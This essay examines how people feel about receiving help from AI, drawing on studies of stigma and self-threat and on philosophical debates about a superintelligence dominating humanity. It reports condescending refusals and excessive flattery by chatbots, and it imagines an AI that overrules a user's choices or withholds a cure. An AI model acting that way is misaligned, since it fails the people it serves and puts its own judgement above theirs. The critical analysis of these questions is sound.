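*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, some of them over six months. One felt no shame with the chatbot but always felt judged by a person, "even though they're not judging". A kinder helper could not have removed that shame, because it came from having a person there at all. Another participant, who had only a chatbot, wished for somebody to talk to.

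There is also some evidence that people who feel more ashamed value AI help more. Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, analysed written answers from 395 users of Ash, a chatbot built for emotional support. The 74 who mentioned shame or stigma as an obstacle to therapy rated Ash about 0.45 points more helpful on a five-point scale than the other users did. The difference appeared only among people who had already seen a therapist, perhaps because they knew from experience what Ash spared them.

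Shame accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in these ratings, and ashamed users didn't use Ash more often than other users. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the study surveyed Ash's own users. People who had tried Ash and disliked it had little reason to reply.

Other people can still learn of the need. The company that runs a chatbot usually keeps a record of the conversation, and Vecchione and colleagues point out that users expect a privacy the law doesn't give them. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, one person in five was afraid of what might happen if they told a professional how they felt. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried that nobody would look after him if she were admitted to a hospital. For someone in her position, a stored record could matter more than a friend's disapproval.

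### Requested and unrequested help from ChatGPT

These users described their own habits, so their accounts don't show how the same person would react to the same help from a human. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested this by asking people to imagine a situation at work. Harari also led the earlier workplace studies in which unrequested help from colleagues increased self-threat.

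In the first experiment, 761 full-time American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Half imagined getting help from ChatGPT and half from Taylor, a colleague who wrote to them on Microsoft Teams. In each group, some asked for the help, while others saw a message pop up that began, "Hey, let me help you with this." The wording was otherwise nearly the same for both helpers.

Participants then rated their agreement with five statements, such as that the helper "makes me question my competence", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their self-threat score is the average of these ratings. They also rated how willing they would be to accept the help. The table gives the averages for this experiment and for a second one, which involved only AI help.

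| Experiment | Help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| First | ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| First | Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| First | ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Second | AI, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Second | AI, unrequested, asks permission | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Second | AI, unrequested, acts at once | 2.84 | 5.08 |

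Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help whether the helper was Taylor or ChatGPT, but the gap was much larger for Taylor (roughly 0.8 standard deviations) than for ChatGPT (roughly 0.25). Once other factors were set aside, whether the help was requested explained about 7 per cent of the variation in people's answers for Taylor and less than 1 per cent for ChatGPT (partial eta squared of 0.069 and 0.008).

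The gap between requested and unrequested help was smaller for ChatGPT than for Taylor because people found requested help from ChatGPT more threatening, by about half a standard deviation (partial eta squared = 0.021). When nobody had asked for help, the two helpers did not differ significantly.

Every average was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant denied feeling threatened in every condition, though less firmly in some than in others.

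Harari and Amir attribute the result to reciprocity. People who ask Taylor for help can expect to help Taylor another day, which protects their sense of being competent colleagues. They have no such chance with ChatGPT. If Harari and Amir are right, the lack of a creditor that so relieved Jimmy also makes the help threatening.

They did not test this explanation, because they never asked participants whether they had thought about returning the help. Their questionnaire also suggests another explanation. One of its five statements was that the participant would probably lose status for using the helper's ideas. A worker might agree with that because her manager disapproves of ChatGPT, whether or not she could return the favour. Other statements, about challenges to her status and ability, could have reminded her that the software might replace her.

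Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a temporary colleague who leaves for good that evening. If the prospect of returning the help is what protects people, asking this colleague should feel about as threatening as asking ChatGPT.

The interviews and the experiment may not conflict. Jimmy wanted advice about his relationships, whereas Harari and Amir chose a task on which other people would judge the participant's work. According to the threat-to-self-esteem model, help hurts most in areas where people take pride in their ability. A consultant could be glad to ask a chatbot about her mother-in-law and still dislike needing it for her slides.

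Self-threat doesn't fully explain why people turn down AI help. Participants who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help, but they answered the questions about threat and willingness in the same sitting, so the threat may not have caused the reluctance. Unrequested help was also less welcome from ChatGPT than from Taylor, although it was no more threatening. Some participants may have expected Taylor's ideas to be better.

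### Asking permission first

In the second experiment, 571 American workers imagined using PPointAI, a fictional AI add-on for PowerPoint. Some asked it for help. Others saw a pop-up message that offered help and ended, "Would you like me to proceed?" A third group learned that PPointAI "took the liberty" of drafting the presentation already.

Asking permission did not make unrequested help less threatening. Average self-threat was slightly higher when PPointAI asked first than when it went ahead without asking, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of unrequested help were about a third of a standard deviation more threatening than requested help, and the type of help explained about 2 per cent of the variation in self-threat.

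The message that asked permission also began with "let me help you with this". The user can decline the draft, but she has still read a suggestion that she needs one.

An offer of help implies less about the person receiving it if everyone gets it. A spelling checker underlines the managing director's mistakes as well as the trainee's, so few people take the red line as a comment on themselves. Participants who read about PPointAI only once could not know whether it also interrupted their colleagues. With repeated use, an office worker might come to see such a message as a feature of the software and stop minding it. Harari and Amir agree that only longer studies of real systems could show whether the threat fades.

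The researchers suggest letting users choose in advance between help on request, suggestions, and automatic help, perhaps with a different setting for each kind of task. A worker who has switched suggestions on has in a sense requested them all. They haven't tested this idea, but it avoids the weakness of the permission message, which lets people choose only after the offer has appeared.

### The stigma of having used AI

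Colleagues may find out that someone has used a chatbot, even if the chatbot doesn't disclose it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University, reports four experiments with about 4,400 people. Participants who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace than if they had used an ordinary tool. They were also less willing to tell their manager about it.

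Their fears were justified. Other participants read descriptions of employees and rated those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got help from another source or none. In a simulated hiring task, managers who rarely used AI tended to avoid candidates who used it often, while managers who used it often preferred them. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

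Using a chatbot carries a stigma because others suspect that the user avoids effort, whereas people in the market-day queue are stigmatised for showing that they are short of money. Needing help does not explain the suspicion, since help from a colleague did less damage to the user's reputation. The stigma is closer to the one that unemployed people face when officials wonder whether they have really looked for work.

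Such judgements may not reflect the quality of the work. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the software company Atlassian that found employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even when the work was equally good. Employees therefore have a reason to hide the help, and hiding it can itself be a burden.

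For *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from classmates and teachers. One switched to another tab when his professor walked behind him, and another dimmed her screen. A third student judged classmates she saw using ChatGPT, so she wouldn't use it in front of strangers. One class shamed its teacher for getting ideas from AI.

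Some students were ashamed of using a chatbot even when the rules allowed it. One felt bad when he asked only for an example problem. He told himself that he should be doing the work alone, and thought that a real computing student wouldn't need a chatbot. Like the father with the plain box of groceries, he was ashamed even though the help was private.

Some of this discomfort is guilt rather than shame. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish shame, which concerns the kind of person one is, from guilt, which concerns something one has done. One student felt guilty while a classmate lamented a poor mark, and she may have been right to if her own mark was better because of AI. The researchers designed their interviews to bring out shame and guilt, so the 19 students' accounts can't show how common these feelings are. The accounts do suggest that the feelings don't reliably change behaviour, since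 students who felt ashamed often kept using AI and became more secretive.

### Asking colleagues less

People who get help from AI may also ask other people for less help. Chow and colleagues gave 248 American office workers short descriptions of tasks, some done with AI and some without, and asked whether they would then seek a colleague's feedback. On a five-point scale, they were about 0.24 points less inclined to ask when the task was done with AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points. There was no clear drop for looking up facts or getting reassurance about a piece of work.

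Chow and colleagues describe this as an erosion of relationships, but part of it may be harmless. Some participants said they would need less help from colleagues, who may be grateful for fewer interruptions. The tasks were also imagined, and the researchers recruited only people who used AI several times a week and didn't distrust it. Workers who dislike AI might react by asking their colleagues for help more often.

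People can still lose something by asking an AI assistant instead of a person. Hobbes observes in *Leviathan* that asking someone for help honours them, because it shows that one thinks they have the power to give it. A trainee who takes every question to a chatbot no longer honours her colleagues in this way, and she does not build up the small debts that give people a reason to look out for one another. It is a relief to escape a debt to a rich neighbour that one could never repay, but most debts between colleagues are small enough to repay within days.

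In the same experiment, people were about 0.31 points more willing to ask a colleague for help if they had used the AI in a workspace their colleagues could read than if they had used it privately. Some said that colleagues would see they had already tried, or that there would be nothing left to disclose. So an onlooker can sometimes make it easier to ask for help. But the colleagues were imaginary, and a worker whose real team thinks AI users are lazy may prefer to keep the conversation private.

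### Replies that talk down to the user

An AI system can also embarrass the user directly through the wording of its replies. The clearest evidence comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), by Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked three chatbot models questions about science and common misconceptions, and placed a short description of the user before each question. The descriptions varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

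All three models tended to answer less accurately when the user was described as having little education or weak English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11 per cent of questions from less educated users who weren't native speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no description. The researchers read the refusals and judged the wording condescending, patronising or mocking in 43.7 per cent of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1 per cent for highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English.

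By these numbers, only about one question in twenty from such users met with a condescending refusal. Real users also rarely mention how long they stayed at school, but they reveal something similar in how they write. To test the effect of this, Eve Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, wrote to two versions of ChatGPT in several varieties of English. Native speakers of these varieties judged the replies to Nigerian, Jamaican, Indian and other less favoured forms of English about 15 per cent more condescending than the replies to standard American or British English.

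The companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens today. Researchers would need to repeat the tests on each new model, because a user can't detect the problem alone. A Nigerian nurse who gets a patronising answer doesn't see the answer that a nurse in Boston would have got. The Black students in the experiment on assumptive help likewise couldn't tell whether the helper had treated them differently.

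It is harder to say who has insulted her. If the model has no attitudes, no one looked down on her when the reply appeared. But a company that could have compared replies across dialects and didn't bother has treated some customers as less important than others. The school with blue tickets for free dinners was at fault in the same way.

Flattery can be condescending too. An adviser who praises every draft treats the writer as someone who can't bear criticism. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 74 per cent of users had encountered excessive agreement from a chatbot, and they rejected it more firmly than any other behaviour. They rated the importance of honesty about uncertainty and limitations at 4.46 out of 5, and that of emotional warmth at 3.99. Some of Wan and Hwang's interviewees had turned to AI because their friends always took their side, and the AI may have done the same.

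### What a user could owe

Unlike an organ donor, an AI assistant gives up nothing when it answers a question. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) assume that present AI systems have no experiences and so no welfare that a user could improve. On that assumption, supplying the electricity a system needs to run does not make it better off in the way that a meal makes a neighbour better off.

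On that assumption, there is nobody to repay. A user who feels grateful to a chatbot is making a harmless mistake about what it is. If some AI system turned out to have welfare of its own, its users might owe it something.

The company behind the assistant has interests, and Earp and colleagues point out that any payment goes to the company, not the system. A subscriber has paid for the help and owes the company no more thanks than a shopper owes a supermarket. A chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month, whereas one person Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had given up on therapy at $200.

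People who use a free version aren't receiving charity either. The company gains their attention, the information they disclose and perhaps their future business. It may also train new models on their conversations, in which case they give something back without being asked. The company may be indebted to them, as it may be to the people whose writing went into the original training.

The rich neighbour could expect the family to put up with her dog, but a software firm can't expect favours from its users. It can raise the price of an assistant, change how it behaves or withdraw it, and users who have come to depend on it must adapt. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update in April 2025 after users complained that it validated them too much. Removing the update was probably good for users, but they had no vote on its release or its removal.

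This power hardly matters to a user who can easily switch to a rival assistant. But when someone confides in a chatbot because therapy is too expensive and friends are far away, it comes close to domination, which means being subject to someone who can interfere in one's choices at will. Vecchione and colleagues found that people often kept using chatbots despite worrying about depending on them, because the alternatives were harder to reach. They argue that because companies profit from continued use, they have an incentive to deepen this dependence.

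The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives this some support. Users relied more on AI if their chatbots acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking. The correlations were modest, between 0.24 and 0.33, and people who already relied heavily on a chatbot may have prompted such replies. Even so, a chatbot can't guarantee the confidentiality it promises, because the company decides who reads the records.

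Earp and colleagues see a dilemma for companies that sell AI friends. If the product keeps reminding a lonely user that it doesn't care about her, she may be hurt. Without the reminders, she may tell it things she would tell only someone who cared about her. Patients can feel well looked after by a nurse they know is paid, but people don't expect to pay a friend for listening.

### Helping the AI in return

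If people mind being unable to return help, a designer might let them help the AI. Roboticists have built "weak robots" on this principle, including a rubbish bin that can't pick up litter and relies on passers-by to do it. *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people seemed happy to help, but that nobody had properly tested why.

Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment with 295 people and a chat program called Chati. Most participants read that Chati was developing a messaging app and wanted their opinions on it, while 36 skipped this part. The researchers measured mood, loneliness and self-esteem before and after. Loneliness fell by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale among the helpers and by 0.16 among the others. Self-esteem rose by 0.04 among the helpers and fell by 0.02 among the others, which was not a significant difference.

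The details of the request mattered more than the act of helping. People's mood improved when the program explained how it would use their answers, but not when it only thanked them. Self-esteem rose slightly, by about 0.11 points, among people told that helping was optional, but not among those given no choice. However, the researchers left out 93 people who declined to help. People told they had a choice could refuse most easily, so those who remained in that group may have been unusually willing from the start.

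The experiment doesn't show that helping an AI restores balance, because Chati had not helped the participants with anything first. A proper test would have an assistant give people useful help, let only some of them do something for it afterwards, and then measure self-threat. Harari and Amir similarly suggest that assistants could acknowledge what a user has contributed, and they also call the effect an open question.

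It also matters whether the assistant really needs the help. Kant advised the rich man to act as though the poor man had done him a favour by accepting, and an AI company could easily program an assistant to do the same. The messaging app in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did not exist. A user who discovered such a trick would learn that the company thought she needed to be humoured, which is a worse message than an unreturned favour sends.

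Users can give something real in return for help, because they know things that assistants get wrong. If a woman points out that the clinic in her town closed last year, the company could tell her when it has fixed the answer. She would have helped the company and the next person who needs a clinic. The assistant itself would be no better off, but she might not mind, since it makes more sense to want to help the next patient.

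## A helper far more capable than any person

The woman who reports that a clinic has closed can help an AI company because she knows something its assistant got wrong. But we can imagine an AI that no person could correct. It cures diseases, teaches and solves problems better than any human. It helps everyone who asks, charges nothing and needs nothing in return.

The best AI systems of late 2026 do better than most specialists on some written problems in mathematics and science, and can work alone for hours on a programming job. But they still make mistakes that a person has to catch, and the companies that run them charge for access and restrict who may use the most powerful ones.

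Ruth, a family doctor in a small town, turns to the imagined AI when her nine-year-old daughter, Nell, develops a brain tumour that no doctor can treat. The AI designs a drug, the hospital gives it to Nell, and she is back at school by Easter. Ruth is overjoyed. She couldn't have discovered that drug in a lifetime. Over the summer she notices that her patients have started checking her advice with the AI, and that they are right to do so.

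### Kept as pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of future computers that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that he rather liked the idea. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. Luck (2024) outlines Sparrow's argument in *Freedom, AI and God*.

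1. We should want to be free.
2. If we want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI would dominate us.
4. So we should not want such an AI to exist.

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the person subjected to it has no control over it, even if it is kindly meant. A horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose can go wherever it likes, but only because the rider allows it.

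Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only for their good, but it would still be a benevolent dictator. It might ask people what they wanted and listen to the answer, as governments do. But Sparrow thinks government power is compatible with freedom only because citizens can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing the government. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that people could not overthrow a superintelligent AI.

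Designers might instead make the AI incapable of wanting to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that they could do this, or that something with such limits would count as an agent. Fixing its aims permanently would also be risky, because its idea of what is good for people might come to differ from theirs.

Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test, which holds that free citizens can look one another in the eye without bowing or flattering, even if one is much richer. People who lived beside a superintelligence would have a reason to please it, as cats and dogs please their owners, in case it changed its mind. Sparrow concludes that a concern for freedom gives us a strong reason to halt AI research if it really might lead to superintelligence.

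### The same argument about God

Morgan Luck replies that all this would be equally true of God. He needs only a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI, not the God of any particular religion. This being must be able to intervene in the world, but it may never have done so.

People would have no control over what even a good God did, and they couldn't depose God or look God in the eye as an equal. Believers also hold that God cannot want to do wrong, yet they still consider God an agent, so an AI that couldn't want to harm people might be an agent too. Sparrow's argument therefore implies that people should hope God does not exist, and anyone who hopes God does exist must reject one of its premises.

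Luck rejects the first. He imagines that a friendly AI helps people to transform themselves, and they become decadent and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. They go ahead if the AI can never act against human interests, but if it can, it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be while something is still able to stop us when that is the right thing to do.

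Sparrow could accept the conclusion about God. Thomas Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God and doesn't want the universe to be like that. Unlike the existence of God, building a superintelligence is something people will decide. Luck also defines God as good, but admits he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

His story about the aliens also proves too little to support his conclusion. The AI in it stops people from killing others, as we expect the police to do, and Pettit would allow police powers that citizens control through the law. The story gives Ruth no reason to want an AI that could overrule her decisions about her own life.

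Luck's comparison with parents comes closer to that. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. But a court can take a child away from cruel parents, and parents lose most of their power when the child grows up. Luck does not claim that adults are like children compared with an AI.

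### Whether the help is the problem

Sparrow's complaint is about power, and it would apply even if nobody ever received any help. A superintelligence that worked only on number theory and ignored the sick would still dominate people if it could block any of their actions.

An AI can also help people without having that power. Suppose Nell's drug came from a system that only answers questions and that voters could switch off at any time. It would dominate nobody, but Ruth might still go home feeling useless. So giving people control over the AI would meet Sparrow's objection, but it would do very little to help Ruth.

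Both complaints apply when people become dependent. If medical schools closed because nobody needed doctors, anyone who could withdraw the AI would have enormous power over the sick, whose right to refuse its help would be about as useful as the family's right to refuse a parcel when the cupboard is empty. People who confide in today's chatbots because they can't afford a therapist are already in a milder version of this position. A country could reduce the danger and still let Nell have her cure by continuing to train doctors, publishing drug recipes and making sure that no single company or government controlled the only system.

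### Ashamed of being born

The German philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) called something like Ruth's feeling "Promethean shame", after the Titan in Greek myth who made people out of clay and stole fire for them. He described it in a 1956 book, which Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) announced as available in English for the first time.

Anders begins with his diary from California in March 1942. He had visited an exhibition of new technology with a man he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as though they were too clumsy to be seen beside it. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed that he had been born, by an ancient and haphazard process, while the machines had been designed.

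Anders argues that most people have no reason to be proud of machines as human creations, because hardly anyone made them. Most people come across machines as things in shops that they can or can't afford. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* quotes his description of a man seeing a computer at work for the first time. The man murmurs, "My god, it's incredible what it—the machine—can do!", and feels uneasy in his own skin instead of congratulating the human race.

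Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* points out that a person can feel Promethean shame without another human being or a god looking on, so the privacy that relieves many chatbot users would not protect them from it. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* applies the idea to present AI, and argues that people who measure themselves by the speed and scale of their machines come to see themselves as worth less than what they have made. An essay in Public Discourse (2026) adds that the talent for invention, which is part of what makes human beings great, then becomes a cause of despair.

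T. can be ashamed only if he thinks his worth depends on being as precise as a machine, which is a strange thing to think. Labourers aren't ashamed that cranes can lift more than they can. People are more sensitive about intelligence, because they have long believed it sets them above other animals. But Firth's reply to Wolff applies here too, since only someone who ties a person's worth to talent has to be ashamed of having less of it than a machine.

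*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on Darwall to define dignity as the respect owed to someone because of their status as a person, a status people confer on one another collectively. This status doesn't depend on intelligence, so people don't lose it when a machine is cleverer than they are. But people could stop conferring it. A government that took all its advice from a superintelligence, for example, might begin to wonder why it should also consult people who know so much less.

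Chess suggests that people can live with being outclassed. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's programs would beat anyone. Millions of people still play, and nobody respects the world champion less for being weaker than a computer. This is only partly reassuring for Ruth, because a chess player just needs an opponent of about the same strength, while a doctor needs patients who are better off for having seen her.

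T. hadn't received any help from the machines that embarrassed him. If Ruth's shame is like his, it comes from knowing that the AI exists, and she would feel it even if the AI refused to treat anyone.

### People who need to be needed

Ruth's loss is partly the loss of being useful. *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, discusses this loss in the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction. Its human citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years, and artificial superintelligences called Minds provide whatever they ask for. According to Banks, the only wish the Culture can't satisfy at home is "the urge not to feel useless", so its citizens go out and help less advanced civilisations.

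Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could also do this work better and faster. He compares the citizens to the four children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who go to war with the White Witch although the lion Aslan defeats her. The Minds don't need the humans, he writes, but "the humans need to be needed". He doesn't think a superintelligence can fix this by inventing small jobs for them.

He sees two solutions. People could keep superintelligences out of the part of life in which human beings compete and achieve things, or they could create future people with different emotions, who wouldn't mind. For those already alive, he would prefer a gradual increase in intelligence until they could decide for themselves what should come next. He also wants the first superintelligence not to be conscious, so that nobody creates a new being to take over humanity's leading role.

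One reader of the essay replied that people would still be useful, because trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in a year a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a person can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets to make a widget, but the person gives up only one, so the person should make a widget and leave the gadgets to the Mind. Ruth is unlikely to take much comfort in this, since the person's contribution is worth two gadgets a year out of 2,000, and another reader pointed out that even this disappears if the Mind could make better use of the food and materials that the person needs.

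It also isn't clear how much it would help if the superintelligence were unconscious. An unconscious machine can't look down on Ruth or outrank her, but it can still take her patients, and the children would have been just as unnecessary if Aslan had been a clockwork lion.

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a world without any problems, perhaps because a benevolent superintelligence runs it. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs to machines shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy comes when all effort is pointless, because tiny robots keep people fit while they sleep and machines can put knowledge into their brains. According to reviews collected in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, he assumes an AI that does exactly what people ask. He therefore sets Sparrow's worry aside and concentrates on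 Ruth's.

The Independent lists some of Bostrom's defences against futility. People could still set themselves goals that nobody needs them to achieve, as mountaineers do. They could also care for someone they love, or make a present by hand to express their feelings for another person. Nell wants her mother beside her after the treatment, and a better nurse wouldn't be a substitute. This defence works better for parents and close friends than for anyone else. A bus driver who lives alone, and whose company is mostly his regular passengers, might lose nearly everything that makes him feel needed. One reviewer complained that Bostrom ends the book without saying what would give life meaning in such a world.

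### What Ruth would owe

Nell's life is worth as much to Ruth as a donated kidney is to its recipient, but nobody lost anything to save Nell. Organ recipients often think about the donor's pain or the donor's children. If the AI has no interests, then Ruth, like users of today's assistants, has nobody to repay.

She might owe its makers something, but they built it from other people's work. It learned medicine from centuries of case reports, textbooks and patients' records, perhaps including Ruth's own. Mauss defended social insurance as a return for what workers had already given, and Ruth could describe Nell's treatment the same way.

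Nell, who is nine, has contributed nothing yet, so it is better to think of the AI as an inheritance, which heirs don't have to earn. If humanity inherits medical knowledge, so do children, refugees and people who have never been able to work. The argument is much less comforting if one company owns the AI, because the company could behave like the rich neighbour with the parcels while handing out something that already partly belonged to the recipients.

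People might also be able to give something back if the AI had interests of its own. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) considers what they could offer a conscious superintelligence. The superintelligence would have no use for human intelligence, and it might surpass human art and philosophy. It might value people's bodily and emotional experience, or their culture and the ways they live together. But it might value them for something they take no pride in, such as being funny, much as people value rhinoceroses for their horns.

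If the AI had interests, whether people were treating it justly would be a more urgent question than gratitude. A conscious being that had to work for everybody without pay would be in the position of a slave. Rich Romans often had slaves who knew far more than they did, and used them as doctors and teachers. Most of these Romans don't seem to have felt lowered by their help, since the slaves' rank was so far below their own. Cato the Elder was an exception. Plutarch says he owned an accomplished schoolmaster but taught his son to read himself, partly because he didn't want the boy to owe a slave for something as precious as education.

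### Parents and the dead

Most people have already received more from their parents and earlier generations than they can repay, and few feel humiliated by it.

Parents usually help in order to make their help unnecessary, and people begin to resent it when it goes on after they should have outgrown it. A man of thirty, for example, may resent his mother paying his rent. An AI could follow the parents' example only if people could catch up with it, which is what Yudkowsky hopes for. Bostrom has a parable of this kind, described by Calum Chace, in which a rich man leaves his fortune to a space heater, and the money pays for upgrades until the heater is conscious and more intelligent than any human. The heater can never repay its dead owner, but the gift doesn't leave it inferior.

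If people couldn't catch up, they would be like the man whose mother pays his rent, except that nobody else would be paying their own rent either.

Help from the dead is a closer comparison, because Ruth will never catch up with Edward Jenner, who introduced vaccination in 1796. He has never made her feel small, perhaps because he can't ask her for favours or change his mind, and because everyone else got the vaccine too. It may also help that she can add to what she received. Some years ago she published a short paper on an unusual rash. A few other doctors have found it useful, so in a small way she has helped later patients, as Jenner helped her.

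The AI would take this away from her. If it makes every discovery from now on, her generation will leave behind a great deal of medicine, but none of it will be their own work. They will still leave behind children, languages and laws, and they will have decided on what terms to live with the AI. But someone who went into medicine hoping to add to it will have lost something real, even if she has no mistaken beliefs about what makes a person worthy of respect.

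### A helper that already knows

Wolff's claimant had to persuade an official that she was no good. Ruth might not have to tell the AI anything, because it could work out from a few messages and Nell's medical records that Ruth had missed the early signs of the tumour.

Some people would find confessing to such a helper easier than confessing to a colleague. Believers have confessed to God for centuries while thinking that God already knew, so they can't have been confessing to inform God. But Nietzsche tells a story about a little girl who asks her mother whether God is really everywhere, and says she thinks that's indecent. Nobody had shamed the girl, but she wanted to decide for herself whether to reveal some things.

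Carter's idea that respect means not looking too closely at people's abilities would support her. But that rule is hard for a teacher to follow, and the AI can't explain Nell's drug to Ruth without judging how much chemistry she knows. The designers could have it delete that judgement after the conversation and never pass it to her employer or anyone else. Ruth would then have some reason to trust it with questions she wouldn't ask at work.

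It also matters that the AI is more capable than everyone. People who ask it for a cure, like the unemployed riveter in Jarrow, have no personal failing to explain, because asking shows only a limit that everyone shares. Some requests would still reveal more than that. For example, a man of fifty who needs help to read a bus timetable will know that most people can read one without help.

People would also lose different amounts. Ruth has been one of the cleverest people in her town for twenty years, so she has more to lose than the cleaner at her surgery. Next to the AI, the difference between them looks small. Part of what Ruth is mourning may be an advantage over her neighbours, and an egalitarian needn't regret its loss.

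The experiments give conflicting evidence about how a person in Ruth's position would feel. In Fisher and Nadler's experiment, help from someone unlike themselves raised people's self-esteem, and the AI is very unlike Ruth. But Harari and Amir's office workers felt more threatened when they asked ChatGPT for help than when they asked a colleague. Neither experiment involved a helper that everyone knew to be more capable than any person.

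### Skill without rank

A dentist knows more about teeth than his patients do, but that doesn't make him their superior. An AI could likewise be better than everyone at everything and still rank no higher than a dentist. Its rank would depend on what it was allowed to decide.

Ruth's father, Tom, is 81 and climbs a ladder every August to pick his plums. The AI can estimate his risk of falling far better than he can. If it tells him the odds when he asks and leaves the decision to him, it claims only greater skill, but if it cancels the delivery of his new ladder, it claims the right to overrule him. Luck quotes Pettit's description of paternalism as imposing one's own interpretation of your interests, "discounting yours as inferior". Cancelling the delivery would fit that description even if the AI had no feelings and so could not pity Tom in Anderson's sense.

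Some apparent condescension by machines comes from the people who deploy them. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) gives the example of an older person who feels humiliated because a robot has come instead of a human carer to help with personal tasks, and notes that such reactions vary between cultures. If a council sends robots to poor pensioners while rich ones have nurses, a poor pensioner can reasonably conclude that the council doesn't think he is worth a nurse's time. He couldn't conclude this if rich pensioners used the robots too, or if he had chosen one because he disliked being washed by strangers.

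A tactful designer might make the AI sometimes ask Ruth for her medical opinion so that she felt needed. Kant advised the rich to treat the poor in roughly this way. But if the AI didn't need her opinion, she would be doing one of the invented jobs that Yudkowsky objects to, and when she found out, she would know that somebody had thought she couldn't bear the truth.

### Whether to hold back the cure

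If the designers took Ruth's loss so seriously that they programmed the AI to keep the drug secret for fifteen years, human researchers would have time to discover it, but Nell would die during the first year.

Bostrom describes a similar case in a passage quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024). A technologically advanced civilisation arrives on Earth and decides that preserving the planet's ecosystem "in its natural splendor", including human psychopaths, matters most. Bostrom is attacking people who admire nature as it is, but the visitors resemble the designers who hold back the drug, because both let people die to protect something those people haven't asked them to protect.

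Withholding the drug would also be insulting. It would use Nell's death to give researchers a sense of purpose, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that people appeal to dignity to rule out treating someone as a mere means. The designers would have decided for Nell that dignity matters more than living to be ten, and judged human beings too fragile to be helped.

The researchers wouldn't gain much either. If they knew the AI had the answer, they would be like workhouse paupers made to break stones to keep them busy. If they didn't know, the designers would be deceiving them about the most important thing in their working lives.

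A more serious argument for withholding help is that, in the long run, people who never have to solve anything may lose the ability, and perhaps the will, to look after themselves. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes what a relief it would be to surrender the burden of trying to heal the world. Once people had given it up, they might be unable to take it back if the AI failed or turned against them. But this is a reason to keep teaching medicine, which doesn't require letting anyone die. Students can learn from problems that have already been solved, as children do when they learn long division from a book with the answers in the back.

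Yudkowsky's essay doesn't support withholding the drug either. He says that when people need rescuing, we should do it as fast as possible and then be done. His complaint is about what remains for them to do afterwards.

Less help can be reasonable in activities that people value for their own sake. Chess tournaments forbid players to consult a computer, and the players want a fair game more than they want the computer's help. A group of mathematicians might likewise ask the AI not to publish a proof they were looking for. This works well as long as everyone in the group agrees and nobody outside it needs the result. If one member asked for the proof anyway, the AI would have to refuse or spoil the search for the others. Even if it told that member privately, the others would know they were looking for something already found.

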